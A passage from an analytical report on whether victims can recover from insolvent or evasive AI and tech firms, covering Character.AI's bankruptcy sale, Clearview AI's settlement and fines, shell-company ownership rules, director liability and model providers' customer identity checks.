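Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

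Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself said its business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. An investor had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, based on hopes of future profit. The profit never came, so that valuation was a poor guide to what an injured family could collect three years later.

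A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to collect from it. Without the stay, the first creditor to reach the company's bank account could take everything. A family in the middle of a lawsuit has to wait and then file a claim alongside the company's landlord and software suppliers. A bankruptcy judge can't decide what a death or injury claim is worth for the purpose of paying it. Unless the parties settle, another court has to do that, which can take years.

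Regulators get an exception that lets a state continue a case enforcing its safety or consumer-protection laws. The state can even get a judgment for a specific penalty, but it has to collect that penalty through the bankruptcy like everyone else. Kentucky and Pennsylvania therefore didn't have to drop their cases.

The stay also normally protects only the bankrupt company. Google and the founders remain open to lawsuits from anyone who has not settled with them. The US Supreme Court reinforced this limit in 2024 by rejecting a bankruptcy plan for the drug maker Purdue Pharma that would have freed the company's owners from opioid claims without the claimants' consent.

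### Where injured families rank

Creditors in a bankruptcy are paid in a fixed order. Secured lenders, who have a claim on property such as the company's equipment or patents, are paid first from that property. The costs of the bankruptcy, mainly fees for lawyers and bankers, come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Injured people come after all of these as ordinary unsecured creditors, and share what remains with suppliers in proportion to what each is owed. Fines and punitive damages generally rank lower, and shareholders come last.

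Here is an invented example, in which a bankrupt AI company raises $40 million by selling everything it has:

| Creditor | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $10 million | $10 million |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $8 million | $8 million |
| Priority wages and taxes | $2 million | $2 million |
| Suppliers | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Injured families | $50 million | $12.5 million |
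| State penalties | $20 million | $0 |
| Shareholders | – | $0 |

The suppliers and families together are owed $80 million and there is $20 million left for them, so each gets 25 cents on the dollar. A family with a $4 million claim receives $1 million. If the state penalties ranked equally with the families, everyone in that group would get 20 cents and the family would receive $800,000. Putting penalties last is good for victims, but it means that a fine against an insolvent company mostly punishes nobody. (Liability insurance could change the result, since an insurer may pay a family directly. It is not clear what cover Character.AI had.)

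Character.AI's settlements are confidential, so it is not publicly known how much the claimants are owed, or how much of the $50 million debt, if any, is owed to families. Families who had received their money by mid-July are fairly safe from having to return it, because the bankruptcy rules for recovering recent payments mostly reach back 90 days. Any family still waiting for an instalment in October probably became an unsecured creditor for the unpaid amount.

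### Selling the app "free and clear"

Character.AI planned from the start to sell itself. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker approached the 28 before the bankruptcy and blamed the lawsuits and regulators for deterring bidders. A bankruptcy court can remove that deterrent by approving a sale "free and clear", in which the buyer gets the property without the old debts and creditors' claims attach to the money the buyer pays. Character.AI sought a sale free of all claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the official notice to creditors.

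Outside bankruptcy, the buyer of a business sometimes inherits liability for the seller's defective products, especially if the buyer carries on the same business. Bankruptcy courts in Delaware can cut off this liability. In 2003, the federal appeals court whose rulings they must follow held that TWA's buyer took the airline free of employees' discrimination claims.

The auction took place on December 1, 2026. Character.AI announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for certain of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. About a year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters.

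Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Including Disney's money, the two sales would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash before bankruptcy costs, which is less than the company's reported debt. Some or all of the $7.5 million Disney had already paid by October may count towards its price, which would reduce the amount of new money.

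The judge still has to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, so the buyer may still face the old claims. Smirks and Pangs wanted to avoid them. Its opening contract, for $10 million, required a court order stating that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Under the contract, the order also could not impose duties on the buyer that it had not accepted. The final terms may differ.

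A decent argument for selling on these terms is that a buyer who had to take on lawsuits of unknown size would offer less, or nothing, leaving the families less to share. The app's price rose from $10 million to over $32 million once bidders competed for it. But the result looks much like a phoenix company, because the app keeps its users and leaves its debts behind. The sale is easier to defend, though, because a court supervises the auction and the old shareholders get nothing unless every creditor is paid in full.

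It works less well for people who do not yet know they have a claim. A teenager harmed in 2026 might not connect the harm with a chatbot until years later, when the sale money is gone. An appeals court in New York held in 2016 that the reorganised General Motors could not use its free-and-clear sale to block claims by some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because nobody had given them proper notice. Former Character.AI users might try a similar argument. A lawyer for one minor had filed a statement in the case by the end of October, and the company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

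The buyer raises a further problem because it was a new company whose backer Character.AI tried to keep secret. Smirks and Pangs was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge refused to approve its role unless its backer was disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Faisal (2026) adds in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that one of the firm's venture funds owns the new company outright.

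That disclosure gives future claimants a name, but they may still be unable to collect any money. The buyer will be liable for harm the app causes while the buyer manages it, but the buyer is a new limited-liability company whose main asset will be an app just bought out of bankruptcy. If it can't pay either, claimants ordinarily won't be able to collect from the fund's other investments.

### The states and the users' chats

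The most organised opposition to the sale concerned users' conversations. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of states filed a notice demanding that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy. Oregon's justice department called the coalition bipartisan in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the notice was a reservation of rights and not yet an objection.

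Forty states and the District of Columbia then formally objected to the auction rules, by Rijo's count, as did the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog. On October 30 the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections. A few days later the company published a template contract for buyers of the app that contained none of the nine conditions the states had set, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On November 20, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

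The states seem to have won a concession, as Character.AI now says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But the company can only withhold these if it knows which users are under 18, and some teenagers will have given a false age. The concession also doesn't cover the company's models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect, and wants the court to find out before anyone buys them. A regulator that wanted such a model deleted after the sale would have to pursue the new owner.

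Bankruptcy wipes out debts, but a regulator's order to stop doing something dangerous is usually not a debt, so it survives. A sale can still weaken the order, mainly because the order may bind only the old company, which will have no chatbots left to regulate. State safety laws will apply to the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, from its first day as operator. But unless the judge writes existing obligations into the sale order, a state may have to start a new case about the new owner's conduct.

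### Clearview's offer of a share in itself

Clearview AI collected billions of photos of people from websites and social networks without their permission. It sells a search engine, mainly to police, that can match a photo of a stranger's face to other pictures of that person. An Illinois law on biometric data lets people sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one, without proving that they lost money. Even at the lower amount, claims by a million residents would total $1 billion.

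Clearview had nothing like that. The retired judge who mediated the case doubted that the company had enough money to reach the end of a trial, let alone pay a judgment. If the plaintiffs had pressed on and won, they would probably have pushed Clearview into bankruptcy and become unsecured creditors. The company's most valuable asset was the collection of faces they were suing over, and the obvious way to raise money for them would have been to sell that collection.

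The plaintiffs settled for a 23% share of Clearview's value, worth about $51.75 million on paper at the company's $225 million valuation. The class (everyone covered by the settlement) would get money if Clearview went public or another company bought it. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue for the period from the settlement's approval to September 2027, or sell the class's rights to someone else. Lawyers' fees would come out of any money recovered.

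More than 20 state attorneys general objected that the payout was uncertain and that the settlement did not make Clearview change how it operates. They also objected to the incentives it created, and that objection is hard to answer. If Clearview's value doubled to $450 million, the plaintiffs' share would be worth $103.5 million before any dilution, but Clearview would most likely reach that value by selling more searches of people's faces.

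Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement anyway in March 2025, finding it fair given the risks of the case and Clearview's inability to make a large cash payment. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred Clearview from selling access to its database to most private businesses, which addresses part of the states' second complaint. Given the evidence about Clearview's finances, the plaintiffs may well have got the best settlement available.

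A share of the company's value is a weak deterrent, though. The owners lose 23% whether the company adds another billion faces or none, so they have no particular reason to be more careful. In Shavell's model, damages encourage care because they rise with the harm, whereas the size of this payment depends on how well the company does.

### Fines that Clearview ignores

European privacy regulators had more ambitious goals. They ordered Clearview to stop processing the faces of their countries' residents and fined it roughly €100 million in total, but they have had less success collecting.

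| Regulator | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled it in 2023; a higher one reversed that ruling in 2025 and sent the case back |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more if violations continued |

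Clearview says it has no office or customers in the European Union and that EU privacy law doesn't apply to it. It appealed only in the UK. Lack of money is a secondary obstacle to collecting the fines, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines, and a company with no property in Europe has nothing there to seize.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chairman said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable for failing to stop the violations. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A manager in New York who can ignore a European fine might still worry about being arrested on a trip to Austria. Neither attempt seems to have led to a personal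 fine or conviction.

### Whether anyone upstream paid

In both cases the product survived. Character.AI's shareholders are likely to lose their entire investment, but the app is set to continue under an owner with fewer obligations. Clearview's owners kept their company and most of its value, and it continued to run face searches.

Google may be the only supplier to either company that has paid victims. It was a party to the January settlements and had far more money than Character.AI, but the terms are secret, so it could have paid most of the total or none of it. Few model or cloud providers are as close to a customer as Google was to Character.AI. The families' case rested as much on Google's past employment of the founders and its $2.7 billion deal with the company as on the cloud computing it provided.

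No supplier appears to have contributed to Clearview's settlement. The plaintiffs had also sued its founders and Macy's, a department-store chain that had used the search engine as a customer. Clearview took its photos from companies such as Facebook and Google, which had told it to stop. It built its own matching software, just as Character.AI built its own models, so neither set of plaintiffs had an outside model provider to sue. The victims of a small deployer that rents access to a model through an API might have one.

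## Company registers and the people behind shell companies

When a company cannot pay, the people who ran it may still have money. The Dutch privacy regulator had this in mind when it said it would look into Clearview's directors, and the FCC has considered barring the owners of removed phone carriers from running new ones. A regulator can do either only if it knows who these people are. Company registers and the firms that set up companies for customers are supposed to have this information but often lack it.

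### Buying an untraceable company by email

In most countries a customer can pay an incorporation firm to register a company. The Financial Action Task Force, a body that governments created to fight money laundering, says these firms should find out who their customers really are. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them, to test whether the firms do this.

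For the report *Global Shell Games*, researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious people, according to Sharman's 2014 post *Global Shell Games* on the Global Anticorruption Blog. Some were ordinary consultants from low-risk countries, and others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails' content.

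Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Many firms never replied. Some may have been suspicious and others may have missed the email, so the share of all firms willing to sell an anonymous company was lower than 48%. The researchers stopped before buying anything, so a firm might have asked for a passport later.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reported that firms complied less when a customer offered to pay a premium, but that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Customers who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply to them were less likely to follow the rules, perhaps because the careful firms had dropped out.

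Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found, surprisingly, that those in rich OECD countries complied less than those in tax havens. A deployer might therefore have found it easier to hide in the United States than in a Caribbean tax haven.

The emails date mainly from 2011 and 2012, and many countries have tightened their rules since. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the experiment and compared firms' behaviour with a global dataset of regulatory changes from 1990 to 2015. They treated rules and behaviour separately because incorporation firms can ignore a rule their country has adopted.

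### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States tried to collect the information itself through the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A company had to name everyone who held at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it, and give each person's date of birth, address and identity document number. Supporters said this would help the authorities uncover abuses of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. The register was closed to the public, so it would have helped prosecutors more than private claimants.

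Reporting began in January 2024. That March a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass the Act, but the ruling protected only the plaintiffs. In December a Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, and a second nationwide block ended in February. The government had been defending the Act in court, but in March 2025 the Treasury said it would not penalise American companies or their owners, and FinCEN exempted them from reporting.

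An appeals court reversed the Alabama decision in December 2025 and upheld the Act, but this did not restore the reporting duty. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect on August 14, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

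Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report. A foreign company that only runs a website for American customers usually doesn't need to register in any state, so the rule tends not to cover it. Because Sol Ecom, the Florida corporation that San Francisco linked to Clothoff.io, is American, it doesn't have to report. Smirks and Pangs, the company that won Character.AI's app at auction, apparently didn't have to report either.

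The law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says this is "not necessarily" the end of ownership reporting for domestic companies. Congress has not repealed the Act, so a future Treasury could restore the requirement, though it would have to collect the deleted information again.

### Identity checks in the UK

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Anyone can search its company register, Companies House, for free, but for years the registrar had little power to check what people entered. According to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, the register has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader (*Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026).

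Since November 18, 2025, nobody can register a new UK company until its directors have verified their identities. The company's "people with significant control", roughly the British term for beneficial owners, have 14 days after registration to verify theirs. Both can do so on a government website or through an authorised agent. Some of these agents are incorporation firms like those that failed the shell-company experiment, although Companies House must now approve them and a money-laundering supervisor must oversee them. Existing directors had until their company's next annual filing, in November 2026 at the latest, to verify their identities.

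Around 90% of live UK companies had complied with identity verification rules a year after they began (Companies House, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy*, 2026). By November 11, 88.1% had complied and another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026). That 11.4%, about 630,000 of the 5.5 million companies on the register, may include companies that had done nothing except receive a warning.

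At the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had verified their identity with Companies House, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). The registrar sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption, and about 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default in May.

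The scheme also has gaps. The government has set no date for extending the checks to limited partnerships or to companies that serve as directors of other companies. A British company must have at least one human director, so a corporate director can't replace every verified person. But verification only establishes that a director exists, not that the director makes the decisions.

Penalties have been small so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the first three convictions, which a London court handed down in September with fines of £80 to £307. All three directors had verified their identities before the hearing, one only days before. Nothing in the account suggests they were fraudsters, and they were probably much easier to find than the owner of an undressing app.

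Refusing to register a company is a stronger sanction because it works before the company can owe anybody money. Companies House has also used newer powers to clean up old entries, removing 145,000 registered office addresses and 73,000 incorporation documents between March 2024 and May 2026 that it suspected people had used without the owner's consent. This makes it harder for people to conceal their identity by using a stranger's name.

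### What banks ask

Banks collect some of the information that FinCEN no longer requires. Before opening an account, an American bank must get a customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is a person. Since 2018 it has also had to ask most companies to name anyone who owns at least 25% of the business and one person who controls it. British and European banks have similar duties. They must also understand what the customer does and watch for transactions that don't fit.

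These records helped the states find Spiller's undisclosed businesses. But an American bank can generally rely on what a company says about its ownership, unless the bank has reason to doubt it. The bank checks that the named person is real, but doesn't have to prove that they aren't acting for someone else. A bank may never directly question a deployer who takes cryptocurrency or collects card payments through an intermediary.

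### Piercing the corporate veil

A claimant who knows the owner's name can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil. American tests vary by state, but the claimant usually has to prove that the owner treated the company as an extension of themselves, for example by paying personal bills from its account or keeping no separate records. The claimant usually also has to prove that respecting the company's separate existence would lead to fraud or injustice. Having too little capital for its risks counts against a company, but courts seldom pierce the veil for that reason alone.

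Robert Thompson, an American law professor, examined about 1,600 reported decisions in a 1991 study and found that courts pierced the corporate veil in about 40% of them. In claims over injuries and other civil wrongs, the rate was 31%. Successes are probably much rarer as a share of all unpaid judgments against small companies, because Thompson could count only cases in which someone had thought the argument worth making and a court had published a decision.

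English courts are stricter about veil piercing. In Prest v Petrodel (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited it to people who already have a legal obligation and deliberately use a company to evade it. A founder who forms a company and then launches a harmful app has no such obligation when the company is formed, so a claimant would need another ground for suing the founder, however little money the company had.

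The people behind a shell company can often be held liable themselves, because a person who personally commits a wrong can be liable for it even while acting for a company. This is how the FCC could propose fining Spiller and Mears along with their businesses. It is harder to hold directors liable when they approved or ignored what happened but didn't do it themselves.

### Fining directors for nuisance calls

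Britain passed a rule for such directors because companies that made nuisance calls kept dissolving. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules on marketing calls, could fine a company up to £500,000. Between August 2012 and August 2018 it issued 89 fines worth £9.3 million, according to the culture ministry's *Government response to nuisance calls & messages consultation* (DCMS, 2018). Insolvency prevented full payment of 38 of these fines, worth about £5.4 million. The ICO recovered £81,752 of that, or 1.5%.

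Since December 17, 2018, the ICO has been able to fine directors up to £500,000 each for a serious breach, in addition to fining the company. It has to show that the director agreed to the breach, connived in it (knew and let it happen), or allowed it through neglect. Someone who was a director at the time can still be fined after resigning. The UK government's *No escape for company bosses responsible for nuisance calls* said rogue directors now had "no hiding place", and the ICO's head of nuisance-call enforcement expected the new power to make fines easier to recover.

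The ICO does not appear to have fined any director under this power in the eight years since. Jon Baines, a data-protection specialist, knew of no such fine when he wrote *Ineffectual powers* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2022). In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the ICO (2023) said that it "does not pursue directors personally for payment". Its list of fines for 2025/26 includes two individuals, fined £50,000 and £200,000 under the marketing rules, but they seem to have traded in their own names rather than through companies.

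Companies have continued to avoid paying. The ICO told the same person that it had penalised 135 organisations between 2018 and 2022 and that 30.7% had not paid. That is lower than the 43% of fines affected by insolvency before the law, but the later figure includes large firms that leaked personal data and could afford to pay. Fitri, writing in the New Statesman, counted 34 fined companies that had gone into liquidation since 2017.

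In July 2026, the ICO fined Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys £240,000 for making 575,000 calls in six months to people who had opted out of marketing. Some calls used recordings by voice actors, which made people think they were talking to someone in the UK. Investigators found WhatsApp messages in which a director and an overseas call centre discussed how to "close and repeat" by calling people until complaints came in and then closing the company, according to the ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026). The ICO also fined a second company that it suspected the same man of directing, but announced no fine for him.

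Better evidence of connivance is hard to imagine. Baines wondered whether the ICO had trouble legally attributing breaches to directors or simply finding them, but it told him only that its choice in the case he asked about was proportionate. The ICO may also expect directors to have little money, or prefer to avoid their appeals. Whatever its reasons, it never imposes these fines, so directors have little to fear from them.

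### Liquidators and bans

The ICO has put more effort into other ways of reaching directors. When a company won't pay a fine, the ICO can ask a court to wind it up, which puts a liquidator in charge of its property and records. The liquidator can sue directors who took money out improperly or kept trading when they should have known that insolvency was unavoidable. Directors often propose the liquidator, and in 2023 the ICO said it was willing to replace such liquidators with its own choice (Jukes, *Data regulator will ‘replace liquidators to pursue fines’*). How much money this has recovered is unclear.

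Home Improvement Marketing was one of the companies wound up this way. It made 2.4 million automated calls in three months of 2023, according to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025). The ICO fined it £300,000 two years later, and the ICO's 2026 list of court orders includes its winding-up.

The ICO has argued that liquidation is a success in one respect, because a nuisance caller that goes out of business stops calling (The Daily Swig's *Information Commissioner’s Office struggling to recoup data breach debts, report suggests*). Liquidation does stop the company's calls, but it may be little punishment for a director who meant to close the company anyway.

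Disqualification is meant to stop directors from starting again with a new company. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, investigates directors. It can ask a court to ban a director for two to 15 years, or accept the director's formal promise to observe a ban of that length. Since 2021 it has also been able to investigate directors of companies that dissolved without going through insolvency. A banned person may not help form or manage a company without a court's permission. Anyone who breaks the ban commits a crime and is liable for debts the new company takes on while they help run it.

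Director bans don't depend on collecting money, and the authorities use them. The ICO recorded 37 disqualifications linked to its cases over the six financial years to 2022/23, peaking at 11 in 2019/20. A list it published in 2026 names 25 directors with bans of three and a half to 12 years. These numbers are small given that the UK received billions of nuisance calls and texts a year, but far more directors were banned than fined.

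Banning directors takes years. Posh Windows, a company in Stoke-on-Trent, made 461,062 calls to people who had opted out, the last of them in April 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office fined it £150,000 in 2022, and it went into liquidation that year without paying any of the fine. Its two directors accepted four-year bans that began in July 2025, more than four years after the calls ended, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors banned after Stoke firm made hundreds of thousands of nuisance calls*. Until then, no ban prevented either of them from running another company.

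### Australia's director numbers and phoenix offences

Australia has tried to make it easier to notice when someone whose company has failed starts another. Since 2021 every new director has had to prove their identity and obtain a director number, and existing directors had until November 2022 to do the same. Directors keep the same number for life, so an investigator with access can connect their old and new companies. The numbers have been much less useful to creditors and customers than to the authorities, because the government abandoned a planned public register that would have used them. It did so in 2023, after a review found that the register could cost up to A$2.8 billion.

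A 2020 Australian law also made the central step in phoenixing an offence. Before a company collapses, its owners often sell its equipment, contracts and customer list to their next company for almost nothing. The law calls this a "creditor-defeating disposition" if the company gets less than a fair price and the transfer keeps property from its creditors or significantly delays their access to it. Directors who do this can face up to ten years in prison. A court can also undo the sale, which may help creditors more than a prosecution would.

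The first court ruling on the new law came in 2022 and concerned Intellicomms, a company that provided interpreters by phone. On the day it went into liquidation, it sold its business for about A$21,000 to a new company that belonged to the director's sister. The court set the sale aside. This remedy suits an interpreting business, which has contracts and systems worth recovering, but it would do less against a deployer that rents a model and can rebuild its product in a weekend. A consultancy estimated that phoenix activity cost A$2.9 billion to A$5.1 billion in 2015–16, and evidence that it has declined is hard to find.

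Australia reaches directors' own money more often through tax law. If a company doesn't pass on the tax it withholds from wages, or pay its sales tax or its workers' pension contributions, the directors become personally liable for the same amount. The Australian Taxation Office sends tens of thousands of notices about such debts each year. It doesn't have to prove that a director connived in the failure to pay, although directors have a few defences. The tax model would be hard to copy for AI because tax rules determine the size of the debt, while the harm from a deepfake or a faulty legal-advice app is harder to calculate.

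### Founders, stand-ins and people without money

Limited liability exists partly so that people will start risky businesses without fear of losing their homes. If an AI start-up's founders had to pay for any harm their product caused, some would take more care and others would never start, including some whose products would have done more good than harm. The British rule avoids most of this deterrent effect by requiring consent, connivance or neglect. But neglect is a vague standard when a product's maker can't fully predict its behaviour, and a cautious founder might read it broadly.

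Identity checks burden each person less, but they apply to everybody. On-time filing of British companies' annual statements fell to 55% as the checks were introduced, according to Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA*. Law Debenture sells help with these filings, so it has a reason to call the rules difficult, but nearly a million warning letters suggest that many honest directors did struggle.

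A public register also exposes company directors' personal information. Britain publishes part of each director's date of birth and a contact address, though directors can usually keep their home address private. Companies House has removed 115,000 officers' addresses that it suspected people had used without consent. The American register avoided most of these problems by not being open to the public, but opponents still objected that the government should not collect data from people it didn't suspect of wrongdoing.

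An owner who wants to stay hidden can hire a nominee director, who signs the company's papers on the owner's instructions. Nominees have lawful uses, and the law generally still requires the company to disclose who controls it, but an owner willing to break the law can leave out that disclosure. The nominee then passes the identity check using their real identity, and any personal judgment a claimant wins is against the nominee, who may own nothing.

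Personal liability also adds little deterrence when the founder has little money. In the earlier example, the $30,000 precaution was worth its cost only if at least $375,000 was at stake, and the small deployer had $50,000. If the law also made its founder liable, and the founder had a house and savings worth $400,000, the total at stake would be $450,000 and the precaution would be worth its cost. A founder with $20,000 would raise the total to only $70,000. The precaution would then save $5,600 in expected liability, so the founder would still skip it. Many founders of small companies are closer to the second case, and Spiller, whose bank account was overdrawn, was poorer than either founder.

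A ban can still take away such people's future income from running companies. How much they lose depends on whether they obey the ban and what other work they could do. A disqualified director can legally take an ordinary job or trade as an individual, and British bans don't stop anyone from renting access to an AI model in their own name.

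## Identity checks by AI model and cloud providers

A company that rents out an AI model could turn away a disqualified director, a fined robocaller or the owner of a closed AI undressing site, but only if it knows who they are. No American or European law appears to place a general duty on model providers to identify their customers, though some of the largest providers have begun to check certain customers' identities.

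Providers can use identity checks to keep bad customers out, to let investigators identify a customer months later, and to enforce bans by recognising people who return under another name. A provider that does one of these well may do the others badly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

An ordinary API account usually requires little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved certain advanced models for organisations that had verified themselves with a government-issued ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

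OpenAI now runs a business check and an identity check, and a product may require either or both. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the requirements for each. For the business check, a company gives its legal name as it appears in official records, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. It should also be ready to explain what it does or how it will use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may compare the answers with business registers. The identity check requires a physical, unexpired government ID and sometimes a selfie. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company can also demand ID from ordinary users and makes no exceptions.

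A customer who fails OpenAI's organisation check keeps the access they already had. OpenAI requires the check only for particular products, so someone who doesn't want those products may never encounter it.

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for ID in 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks when users access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety or compliance measures. The user shows a physical ID to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal. A user who fails gets several more attempts and can then write to Anthropic.

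In June 2026 a spokesperson described a narrower ID requirement. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that it applied to a small group of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. The spokesperson may have been describing only one of the occasions on which Anthropic asks for ID, or Anthropic may have added others later.

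OpenAI and Anthropic ask far more of customers who want help with hacking. Their models refuse many requests that could help an attacker, which also obstructs professional security testers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes some of these refusals for approved customers, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does the same in three tiers.

| Check | Who can apply or is asked | What the provider wants | After a refusal |
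|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Customers wanting certain products or models | Business records, a person's ID, or both | Existing access continues |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | From individuals, ID and a hardware security key; from organisations, details of their security work | Standard models and refusals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Details of the organisation, its abilities and its plans | Standard models and refusals |
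| Anthropic identity verification | Users who receive a prompt | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie | More attempts, then a help form |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business check, description of the work, account security | General models; can reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional testing | The same, perhaps with a lower tier |
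| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same, plus authority to test critical systems; the US government joins the review | The same, perhaps with a lower tier |

Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can apply as well, but they first have to link their cloud account to Anthropic's portal. Anthropic therefore vets these customers even though another company bills them. Microsoft had earlier imposed a similar requirement, making businesses apply and describe their plans before they could use OpenAI's models on Azure.

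Anthropic gives a small testing firm without an industry credential Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old and it has public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. John Spiller's ATX Telco, which was about two months old when it carried its calls, would have failed the age requirement. A provider can check a company's age in minutes, and a new company can't change it. But people can buy an old company instead, as Spiller's stepfather did. The rule also means that an honest new firm has to wait or earn a credential.

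This vetting covers a small part of what people do with models. A deployer needs no approval under either cyber programme to have a model write sales scripts, answer legal questions or act as a teenager's girlfriend.

### Screening, tracing and lasting bans

Checks on paper records are least effective at screening out the companies that cause courts the most trouble, because a new company has no history to examine. Steve Kramer, who commissioned the fake Biden call, could have passed most of the checks that Lingo later agreed to make. Asking how a customer plans to use the service helps more, but a provider can rarely verify the answer in advance. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its extra questions to prevent all misuse and combines them with technical safeguards.

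Passport scans are better used for tracing deployers. The FCC never identified the caller in the Telnyx case. A verified ID would have given investigators a lead, unless the caller had persuaded someone else to provide theirs. Anthropic says that it and Persona will hand over verification data when valid legal process requires them to.

The claimant still has to know which provider to ask, and people harmed by an app usually can't see whose model it runs on. The record also has to be kept long enough for the claimant to use it, and the voters' case against Kramer ended 22 months after the calls. Anthropic sets the limits on how long Persona keeps the images, but its help page doesn't specify them.

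Identity checks are most useful for making bans last. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. When the scheme began, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, so the same person could have verified a series of phoenix companies. Under the stricter rule, each new company needs a different person willing to use their ID. Meta counted at least 170 business accounts in its case against the maker of the CrushAI undressing apps, which would have needed at least 170 people under a limit of one account per person.

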